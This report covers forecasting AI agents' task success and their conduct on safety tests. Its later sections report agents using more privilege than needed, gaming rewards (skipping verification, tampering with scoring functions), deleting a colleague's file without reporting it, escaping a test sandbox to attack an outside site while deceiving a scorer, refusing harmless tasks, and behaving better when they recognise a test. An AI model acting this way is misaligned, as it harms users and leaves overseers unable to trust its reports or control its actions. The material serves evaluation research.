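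A forecast of the total is still useful for deciding when to prepare. In the table of horizons, success on 64-hour tasks rises from 8% to 40% in a year if horizons double every 3.6 months. If safeguards against attacks of that length take a year to build, a developer should start while most such attacks fail. Starting when the horizon reaches 64 hours would be too late, because the model would already complete half of these attacks.

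The total matters more if an attacker can choose among many targets. Suppose a model nearly always succeeds against 8% of targets and nearly always fails against the rest. An attacker with twelve independently chosen targets has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that the model can break into. An evaluator responsible for one target learns only that it has an 8% chance of being among the vulnerable ones, and has to test the model against that system or very similar ones to find out more.

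## Predicting which individual tasks a stronger model will solve

Forecasting results task by task requires estimating how difficult each task is and how capable the next model will be. Researchers can now estimate difficulty fairly well, even for tasks no agent has attempted, but it is harder to estimate the capability of a model nobody has run.

### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

Ge and colleagues estimated the difficulty of tasks in four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, in which agents have to make programs run faster. They did this by fitting the Rasch formula to public records of which agents had solved which tasks. They then fitted a second formula that predicts a task's difficulty from its contents, so it also works for new tasks.

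Language models turn each task's contents into numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the issue (the written description of the problem), the reference solution and the tests, then rates features such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires and how complex the solution is. A GPT-5.4 agent explores the code repository and rates features such as how widely the necessary changes are spread. Another version of the method uses an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the issue and the solution.

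Ge and colleagues score their predictions by AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Suppose two successes had predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failures had 0.7 and 0.2. The success has the higher prediction in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

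The table shows the best version of the method for each test. The upper bound comes from fitting the Rasch formula to all the results, including those the method had to predict.

| New to the method | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Best version | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
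| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Pairings of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Pairings of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

For new tasks, the baseline is the agent's average success rate on other tasks. For new pairings, it is the task's average success rate among other agents, and for a new benchmark, the model's average success rate on other benchmarks. The method closes about 30% to 55% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound on new tasks, and at least 80% on new pairings.

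Predictions often improve when they use more than the issue text. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the issue alone gave an AUC of 0.786, and adding the repository, tests and solution raised it to 0.845. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same additions raised it by only 0.01. The tests may help partly because they sometimes contain requirements that the issue omits, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found. The Rasch formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model can solve any task, so a broken task looks the same as a very difficult one. A high predicted difficulty therefore doesn't show whether a stronger model would succeed.

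### What these results leave out

Every model in these tests also had results in the data used to fit the method. The method estimates a model's ability from that model's own results, so it has no estimate for an untested model. Even in the tests of new pairings, the data already included the model with another scaffold and the scaffold with another model. Ge and colleagues also chose which results to withhold at random, so the remaining data could include models stronger than the one they were predicting, whereas a forecaster has results only from weaker models.

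The AUC figures also partly measure how well a method ranks strong agents above weak ones, which doesn't help forecast which tasks a single model will solve. The baseline for new tasks predicts the same success rate for an agent on every task, yet it reaches 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified because it predicts higher rates for stronger agents. Within a single agent's results, it would score only 0.5. The 0.841 likewise reflects differences between agents as well as between tasks.

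Other agents' results are informative enough to give a baseline of 0.852 for new pairings, but they provide no way to rank tasks that every agent fails. Such tasks are still common. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any current model in four runs. Researchers could rank those 38 by predicted difficulty. To test this approach, they could hide the newest models' results, rank the tasks that older models never solved, and check whether the newest models solve the tasks predicted to be easier more often.

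### Estimating the ability of an untested model

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, estimate a model's ability from its training compute:

ability = *a* + *b* × log(training compute)

They obtained compute figures for 67 language models and used 80% of them to fit the line. For models and questions left out of the fit, the AUC was 0.82, almost as high as the 0.84 on the data used for the fit. This is closer to the forecast needed here, because the line can be used to estimate the ability of an untested model.

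However, the evidence comes from question-answering tests rather than agent tasks. In a related comparison, Truong and colleagues found that much of the predictive power came from question difficulty rather than model ability. Pre-training compute also does not reflect the effect of later training. On AIR-Bench, a safety test, the estimated abilities of four versions of GPT-3.5 ranged from −0.63 to 0.99. If the lowest-scoring version passed a question half the time, the highest-scoring version would be predicted to pass it 83% of the time.

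In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) put this line into the logistic formula, so each question gets its own curve of success against compute. They tested the method on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Abilities estimated from the easier half of a benchmark predicted well the average performance on the harder half. But the method still requires difficulty estimates for the harder questions, which come from earlier models' answers to them.

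A forecast can use the probability a model gives to the correct option, which can rise long before the model chooses that option. Failed agent runs don't provide such a probability, but the steps completed can serve a similar purpose. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but solved whole tasks in only 18.5% of runs.

Forecasts based on easier tasks may be slightly too low for hard ones. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 66 models on 1,055 programming problems from human contests, which were sorted by difficulty. They used the easy and medium problems to estimate a single ability score for each model, then used that score to predict its results on the hard problems. Models released after September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with a predicted 18% or so. The models wrote their programs without a scaffold, so better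 scaffolds can't explain the difference. In most agent data, new models arrive with new scaffolds, and Meng and colleagues conclude that such data can't separate the effects of the model and the scaffold.

### Difficulty from human working time

The time a task takes humans is another way to estimate its difficulty when no model has solved it. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted difficulties to models' results on several benchmarks and compared them with human times for METR's 170 tasks. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variation. Each 2.26-fold increase in human time corresponded to one extra unit of difficulty.

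Liu and colleagues use this relationship to estimate human times from models' results. A forecaster can do the reverse and estimate an unsolved task's difficulty from its human time. Liu and colleagues did not test this. They excluded all hacking tasks in Cybench that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates for those tasks were unreliable.

METR's tasks range from single actions to research projects, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would among tasks of similar length. Nguyen and Fithian account for this in their model of METR's data by letting tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty. Human time also doesn't reflect a cap on success that affects only agents, such as a file missing from their environment. A forecaster could compare the estimate from human time with one based on the task's contents, and be less confident in the forecast if the two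 differ widely.

### Why new successes are hard to predict

Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 short runs can distinguish successive generations of models, but that it is hard to predict which additional tasks a new model will solve. These results seem to conflict. The full evaluation ran each of 107 tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to about 27 billion in total. The 20 short runs, at up to 1 million tokens each, use at most 20 million.

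Both results can hold because the first requires much less information. To distinguish two generations, an evaluator needs only a measure of overall strength, and every run contributes to it. Suppose an older model finishes some fairly easy tasks within 1 million tokens in 20% of runs, and a newer one does so in 60%. In twenty runs of each, the older model would be expected to finish 4 times and the newer one 12, a difference that would seldom arise by luck.

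Predicting which tasks a stronger model will newly solve requires estimating the difficulty of each one, but the older model has no successes on these tasks to estimate it from. Short runs make estimating difficulty even harder. Some AISI hacking tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, so runs of 1 million tokens would all fail on them, regardless of which model was better.

### A forecasting procedure

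Forecasters can still assign useful probabilities if they treat tasks with some successes differently from tasks with none. The following procedure combines the methods above with repeated runs and audits.

1. Run at least three sizes of model several times on every instance, with the same scaffold and token budget. Two would be too few to test a curve's shape.
2. Audit the instances that every model fails, and record whether each one is capped, probably out of reach or still unclear.
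3. For instances with some successes, fit one curve that rises to 100% and another with a lower ceiling. Use both if the data can't separate them.
4. For instances with no successes, look at what happened last time. Among similar instances that the smaller models never solved, count how many the largest model solved.
5. Give each instance a probability that the next model will succeed in one run, and state how strong the next model is assumed to be.
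6. Freeze the forecast by depositing a dated copy where nobody can change it. Include the task versions, scaffold, token budget, number of runs and scoring rule.
7. When the next model arrives, run it under those conditions and score the forecast.

Freezing the forecast prevents the auditor from revising it to fit the results. If the next model solves an instance that the audit called capped, the auditor may be tempted to change the verdict and drop the instance from the score. That success should count against the forecast, because it shows that the audit was wrong or the cap was only partial.

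### A worked forecast

In this invented example, a small, a medium and a large model each have 20 runs on four hacking instances. Their abilities are one unit apart, and the forecaster expects the next model to be one unit stronger than the large one.

| Instance | Small | Medium | Large | Audit | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated: log in with a factory password | 20 | 20 | 20 | No fault | 0.98 |
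| Changing: break into a web server | 3 | 6 | 11 | No fault | 0.72 |
| Capped: write a script that extracts a key | 0 | 0 | 0 | Check looks in an unnamed folder | 0.02 |
| Unresolved: find an unknown flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reference solution works | 0.15 |

The forecaster gives the saturated instance a probability of success slightly below 1 because the next model might fail occasionally. It gives the capped instance a probability slightly above 0 because the model might guess the right folder.

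On the changing instance, a curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts a success rate of 76% for the next model. A curve with a ceiling of 65% fits the three results about as well and predicts 62%. Because the audit found no fault, the forecaster weights the first curve at 70% and the second at 30%, for a combined forecast of 72%.

The unresolved instance has no trend in success rates to extrapolate. Suppose the small and medium models never solved 20 similar instances, but the large model solved six of them, each in about half of its runs. The forecaster gives the next model a 30% chance of being able to solve this instance and expects it to succeed in half of its runs if it can, for an overall success probability of 0.15. This may be too high, because the large model has already solved the easiest of the 20. But the underestimate that Meng and colleagues found on hard problems suggests it could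 be too low, so the forecaster leaves it at 0.15.

The forecaster should record the 30% and the 50% as well as their product, 15%, because the two figures together give a 29% chance of at least one success in five tries. An independent 15% chance on each try would give 56%.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far probabilities were from what happened. For one run, it is

(forecast − outcome)²

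where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score for a whole forecast is the average over all runs, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.72 scores 0.078 if the run succeeds and 0.518 if it fails. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

AUC would be a poor substitute for the Brier score because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged but make the forecasts badly wrong. The Brier score also rewards calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Predictions for single tasks can be well calibrated when the model's own results are available. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that predictions based on ratings of what each question demands were almost perfectly calibrated on questions like those used for training.

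Suppose the next model is now run 20 times on each instance. The table compares the frozen forecast with a forecast of no change, which repeats the large model's success rates of 100%, 55%, 0% and 0%.

| Instance | Next model's successes | Brier score, frozen forecast | Brier score, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 20 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Changing | 16 | 0.1664 | 0.2225 |
| Capped | 0 | 0.0004 | 0 |
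| Unresolved | 7 | 0.2675 | 0.3500 |
| **Average** | | **0.1087** | **0.1431** |

The frozen forecast beats the no-change forecast because it predicted improvement on the two instances that improved. Much of both scores is unavoidable because nobody can predict which runs will fail. Even a forecaster who knew that the model would succeed in exactly 16 of 20 runs on the changing instance would score 0.16 there. The best possible average for these results is 0.0969. The frozen forecast is 0.012 above that, and the no-change forecast is 0.046 above it.

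*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predictions of models' successes, rescales the Brier score so that perfect predictions get 1 and always predicting the model's average success rate gets 0. If the no-change forecast is the zero point instead, the frozen forecast gets 1 − 0.1087/0.1431, or 0.24. A negative value would mean that predicting no change would have scored better.

The next model could easily have matched the large one exactly, in which case the no-change forecast would have scored 0.062 and the frozen forecast 0.075. Four instances are far too few to show which method is better. Showing that would take many instances and preferably several new models.

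For instances with no earlier successes, a positive forecast scores better than a forecast of zero if the new model's average success rate on them is more than half the forecast. For example, forecasting 15% for every such instance scores better than forecasting zero if the average turns out to be above 7.5%.

Saturated and capped instances can hide important differences between forecasts. If the test had 96 more of them, with the same forecasts and results as the two above, the averages would be 0.0047 and 0.0057. Both forecasts would look excellent, although one predicted that no model would find the unknown flaw. Forecasters should therefore report a separate score for the instances that no earlier model had solved.

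The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same score whether the run succeeds or fails, but an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success if the true rate were 1%, and a 10% chance if it were 0.1%. For dangerous tasks, the forecaster should also predict the chance of at least one success in a stated number of tries, and score that prediction separately.

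A forecast may score poorly because the forecaster misjudged the new model's strength rather than the tasks. On the changing instance, the curve without a lower ceiling predicts 66% if the next model gains half a unit of ability and 84% if it gains one and a half. The forecaster can freeze the whole curve along with the 0.72, measure the new model's ability on other tasks, and check the curve's prediction at that ability.

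This measurement doesn't have to use many tasks. When Ge and colleagues estimated new agents' abilities on SWE-bench Verified, a starting estimate based on the agent's model and scaffold helped most at first. An entirely new model has no such estimate, but after about 40 randomly chosen tasks, leaving it out made little difference. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses logs of earlier agents' runs to choose a small set of tasks, then estimates a new agent's total score from them. If the forecast was wrong with the assumed ability but is accurate with the measured one, the forecaster can keep the task curves but should improve the estimate of the next model's strength.

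## Tests of safe conduct and how their results change with model strength

A stronger model can score better or worse than a weaker one on a conduct test, because the result depends on what the model chooses to do as well as what it can do. A weak model may leave a protected database alone only because it can't get in. A stronger model may break in, and its developer may then train the next model not to. Across these three models, harmful behaviour would rise and then fall even though ability kept rising.

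### Ability and inclination

The chance that an agent does harm on a given instance is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

The first is the agent's inclination and the second is its ability. The table gives invented figures for four successive models.

| Model | Inclination | Ability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 12% |
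| C | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| D | 2% | 98% | 2% |

An evaluator who had tested only the first three models would see a steady inclination to do harm and a growing ability to do it, and might forecast that model D would do harm about 39% of the time. But training cuts model D's inclination to 2%, so it ends up with the same score as model A, which has the inclination but rarely the ability. The difference matters if somebody undoes the training or finds a prompt that gets around it, because model D could then do harm up to 98% of the time, while model A could never exceed 5%.

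To distinguish ability from inclination, an evaluator can measure ability separately by permitting the agent to perform the act in an isolated copy of the environment. Forecasters can predict this ability with the methods they use for capability tests, and it sets a ceiling on the rate of harm. Inclination has no comparable curve. A forecaster who expects an ability of 95%, but can only narrow inclination to between 2% and 40%, has to forecast a rate of harm between 2% and 38%.

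Many harmful acts take almost no skill. Any agent that can free up disk space can delete a colleague's file, so the rate of such harm depends almost entirely on the agent's inclination.

The two factors can also affect each other. An agent that can finish a job honestly has less reason to cheat, and an agent that understands its instructions better may notice a limit that a weaker one overlooks. Greater capability can therefore reduce harm even without training aimed at conduct.

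### Refusals when a request hides its purpose

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave eight models 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones in a simulated environment with 53 tools. The harmful tasks varied in length and in how well their purpose was hidden. For example, a search for sellers of bomb-making materials might appear as one step in an agricultural research project. Agents chose their own tools in one version of the test, while in the other they received the right tool for each step and only had to fill in the details. The table shows how often the models refused at temperature zero.

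| Model | Harmful tasks refused, own choice of tools | Harmful tasks refused, tools supplied | Harmless tasks refused, own choice of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76% | 95% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 78% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 73% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57% | 63% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 94% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 70% | 2% |
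| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 40% | 19% |

The better a request's purpose was hidden, the less often models refused it, for nearly every model and task length. The models could apparently recognise the danger when asked. Before each harmful task, Ma and colleagues asked the models whether it could cause harm, and the models put the probability above 99%.

Task length had no consistent effect. Some models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused the longest tasks more often than the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox" and argue that these agents seem safer only because their failure to plan the task looks like a refusal. If so, they resemble model A.

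The results give this explanation only limited support. If poor planning inflated the refusals, supplying the tools should have lowered them, but it raised them for all eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1 also refused only two of the 60 harmless tasks, even though 20 of the 60 were in the longest group. The explanation fits Qwen3-32B better. That model refused harmless tasks slightly more often than harmful ones, so many of its refusals probably had little to do with safety.

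Model size had no consistent effect either. GPT-5 and a smaller model in its family refused at rates within two points of each other when they chose their own tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 18 points more than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in that version of the test, but five points less in the other. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused 47 points more than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which has the same number of parameters but was trained to reason at length before it answers.

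### More access than a task needs

An agent given an innocent request can also do harm by using more power than the job requires. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for this on requests about email, online shopping and computer files. In the first test, a model read one of 600 requests and picked one of 20 "skills", which are written guides to a kind of job. In the second, it received one of 1,543 requests and a skill, with a description of what the skill permits, and picked which tools to use.

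Li and colleagues sorted the skills and tools into five levels of privilege, from viewing data to bulk or administrative control, but did not show the models the levels. For many requests, a broader option would also work and would need fewer details, such as a folder name. The correct choice was the least privileged option that was sufficient. The models named their choices but did not carry them out.

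Failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 52.7% in the first test and from 45.2% to 66.6% in the second. They rose to 75–98% when a broader tool was more convenient and to 71–96% when the request came close to the limits of the skill.

In the second test, any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counted as excessive, even if it could do no damage. Li and colleagues write that the models always erred towards more privilege, but they did not count choices that were too narrow as failures, and such choices made up about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's answers in that test.

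Li and colleagues conclude that restraint does not grow with scale, and that their data do not support expecting the next generation to close the gap. They base this on the three pairs of models in the first three rows of the table. The fourth row compares two successive GPT releases. The last column shows on how many of the eight kinds of request the second model failed less often than the first, and on how many it failed more often.

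| Comparison | Failures, first test | Failures, second test | Better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.4 | 45.5% to 52.7% | 59.3% to 66.6% | 0 / 8 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 40.3% to 35.5% | 56.8% to 47.4% | 7 / 0 / 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to 3.1 Pro | 43.7% to 41.2% | 61.2% to 49.2% | 5 / 3 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 52.7% to 51.2% | 66.6% to 62.5% | 5 / 3 / 0 |

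The results for the two Claude models contradict the paper's statement that no increase in scale brought uniform improvement. Opus did better on seven kinds of request and tied on the eighth, where both models failed only 3.3% of the time.

The decline from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.4 is also less clear than it looks. The second test counted empty or unreadable answers as failures, and these made up 22.8% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 0.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's. GPT-5.4 picked excessive tools less often, in 43.8% of cases against 58.8%. Among usable answers, the rates were nearly the same, at 57% and 59%. The decline in the first test is more convincing because nearly all failures there were excessive choices.

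These comparisons show that no current model is close to reliable on this test, but they are much weaker evidence about the next generation. Only the fourth pair compares successive releases of the same kind of model, and it shows a small improvement. The Claude and Gemini pairs differ in both size and version. Any trend found in models that weren't trained to use the least privilege could also break if a developer began training for it.

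### Safety failures in otherwise correct work

While FORTIS covers only the choice of tools, ShellBench covers the finished work on everyday office and household jobs. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes its first version, in which 12 models attempted 100 tasks in five scaffolds, for a total of 53,100 runs. An agent might have to reconcile receipts with a spreadsheet in a folder that also holds outdated records and a suspicious payment request. A language model grades 90 of the tasks against 721 criteria, 381 of which concern safety.

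EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agent met every correctness criterion in 26,151 of those runs, but failed at least one safety criterion in 2,589 of these (9.9%). *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) later extended the test to 19 models and 84,600 runs. The share rose slightly to 11.2%, or 4,560 of the 40,871 runs that met every correctness criterion. An evaluator who checked only correctness would have missed all of these failures.

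The extended results also imply that runs with incorrect work failed on safety about twice as often, in 22.6% of cases. If weak agents were safe because they could do little, we would see the opposite. This is probably because many of the safety criteria require skill or care. In one task, agents failed by recommending that the user pay the same freight invoice twice or pay an inflated amount. In another, the agent fails if its plan leaves out picking up a child from school. Better models should make fewer such mistakes even if their inclinations stay the same.

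The failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Agents failed the school-pickup criterion in 646 of 846 runs (76%) and the freight criterion in 340 of 846 (40%), whereas 17% of all runs failed at least one safety criterion. Each model had at most 45 runs on a task, so at least 15 of the 19 models must have failed the pickup criterion at least once.

The failure rate on the freight criterion hardly changed when seven models were added to the test. In the first version, agents failed the criterion in 214 of 531 runs (40.3%). If those runs carried over unchanged, the added models failed it in 126 of 315 (40.0%). The similar rates suggest that the task or its grading matters more than the choice of models. But models within each group could still differ widely. For example, the rate would also be 40% if two-fifths of the models always failed and the rest never did.

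Faulty grading may explain some of the shared failures. When people regraded a sample without seeing the original verdicts, they confirmed 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 safety failures. Seventeen failures are too few to estimate the error rate well, but the result justifies auditing any criterion that most models fail. EconoTimes also reports that the grader gave both a pass and a fail to six of 40 unchanged submissions that it assessed repeatedly.

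Whether a newer model scores higher or lower than its predecessor can depend on the reasoning effort setting. An agent passes a ShellBench task only if it meets every correctness and safety criterion. Averaged over three levels of reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of the time and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 58.8%. At the highest level, the newer model passed more often, at 66.4% compared with 64.3%. A forecast of conduct therefore has to specify the effort setting as well as the scaffold.

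### Cheating rates across 20 models

In early December 2026, several news sites reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The finding comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by Gray Swan, a company that also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan measured how often agents built on 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios of ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

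| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal describes it as a share of scenarios, but one scenario out of 25 is 4%, so a share of scenarios could not be 0.8%. The average doesn't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios, which would make it easier to predict and perhaps to prevent.

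The closest comparison of successive releases supports the news reports. The cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the fall is probably real. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though they may also differ from it in size. But not all new models are safe. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the subject of a November 2026 report by Gray Swan, cheated in almost one run in five.

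The results give little evidence that model size matters within a generation. GPT-6.2 Sol, from OpenAI's cheaper line, is probably smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra, but their rates differ by only 0.3 points. Both rates are so close to zero, however, that this test would be unlikely to show an effect of size.

General ability doesn't explain the ranking either. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated equally often, although Fable passed 61.9% of its ShellBench runs and Opus 47.0%. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 58.7%, but every Gemini 4 cheating rate that Faisal gives is at least about twice that of Opus 5.5.

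### How much is due to training

Training can create the inclination to cheat as well as remove it. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit loopholes if the training tasks reward unintended solutions.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work. The most useful comparison is between two DeepSeek models that are the same size because they started from the same base model. According to Paper Notes' summary of the study, also titled *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained heavily by reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time. Because the models are the same size, a difference this large is strong evidence that training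 affects how often a model cheats.

An earlier forum post from 2025, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, compares five models in four scenarios. Claude 3.7 cheated more than its predecessor, Claude 3.5, and more than the later Opus 4, so cheating rose and then fell. A forecaster with results for only two of these three models could have inferred the wrong trend, as would one with results for only models A to C in the invented table.

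Instructions can also change an agent's inclination without changing the model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. Under the original prompt, agents cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, they cheated in 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each had only 23 runs per prompt, so chance could explain small increases.

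Instructions meant to prevent cheating don't always reduce it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a test by METR in which the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. A forecast of cheating therefore depends on the exact prompt, much as a forecast of capability depends on the token budget.

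Capability still matters, partly because a model may cheat when it can't do the work honestly. In the conference abstract of *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman reports that models with almost no cheating on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, and suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. If so, a stronger model will cheat less on an old test partly because it finds the tasks easier, and may cheat again when users give it harder work. An evaluator could check for this by comparing two models only on tasks that both can solve honestly, then adding tasks that neither can.

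Second, weak models are incapable of some kinds of cheating. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the test's scorer. Low rates in 25 scenarios of ordinary work are little evidence of whether a model would do something like this, and a stronger model may be able to do harm that no existing scenario covers.

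The same mistake in training could do more damage in a larger model. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, successful cheating on tasks with serious consequences rose from 28% to 78%. The effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were artificial and alike in structure, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work.

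Training explains the differences between models better than capability does. The clearest evidence comes from two pairs of equal-sized models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, and the two large Qwen models. Within each pair, the models' conduct differed widely. Capability determines which harmful acts are possible and how often an agent has no honest way to finish its task. A forecaster who knows only that the next model will be stronger can therefore predict its ability to do harm, but has little basis for predicting its inclination to do so.

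Changing the environment is sometimes more dependable than either. In Thaman's study, simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents still completed as many tasks. Closing a loophole limits that kind of cheating for every model, including future ones, unless a stronger model finds a way to reopen it.

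### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave better on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose two models each cheat in 10% of runs when they believe the task is real, and never when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 80%, their measured cheating rates will be 8% and 2%. The newer model will appear safer, even though both would cheat equally often in real use.

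Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents a model from remembering an item, but the model might still notice that a company's files look invented or that a loophole is suspiciously convenient. A stronger model would probably be better at noticing, so the resulting error in test results could grow with each release and look like progress in training.

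Evaluators can check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test by running each conduct test in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test and some built from records of real work. If cheating rises as the signs disappear, a forecast for real use should start from the rate in the most realistic version. Even that rate may be too low, because a model could still recognise some realistic versions as tests.
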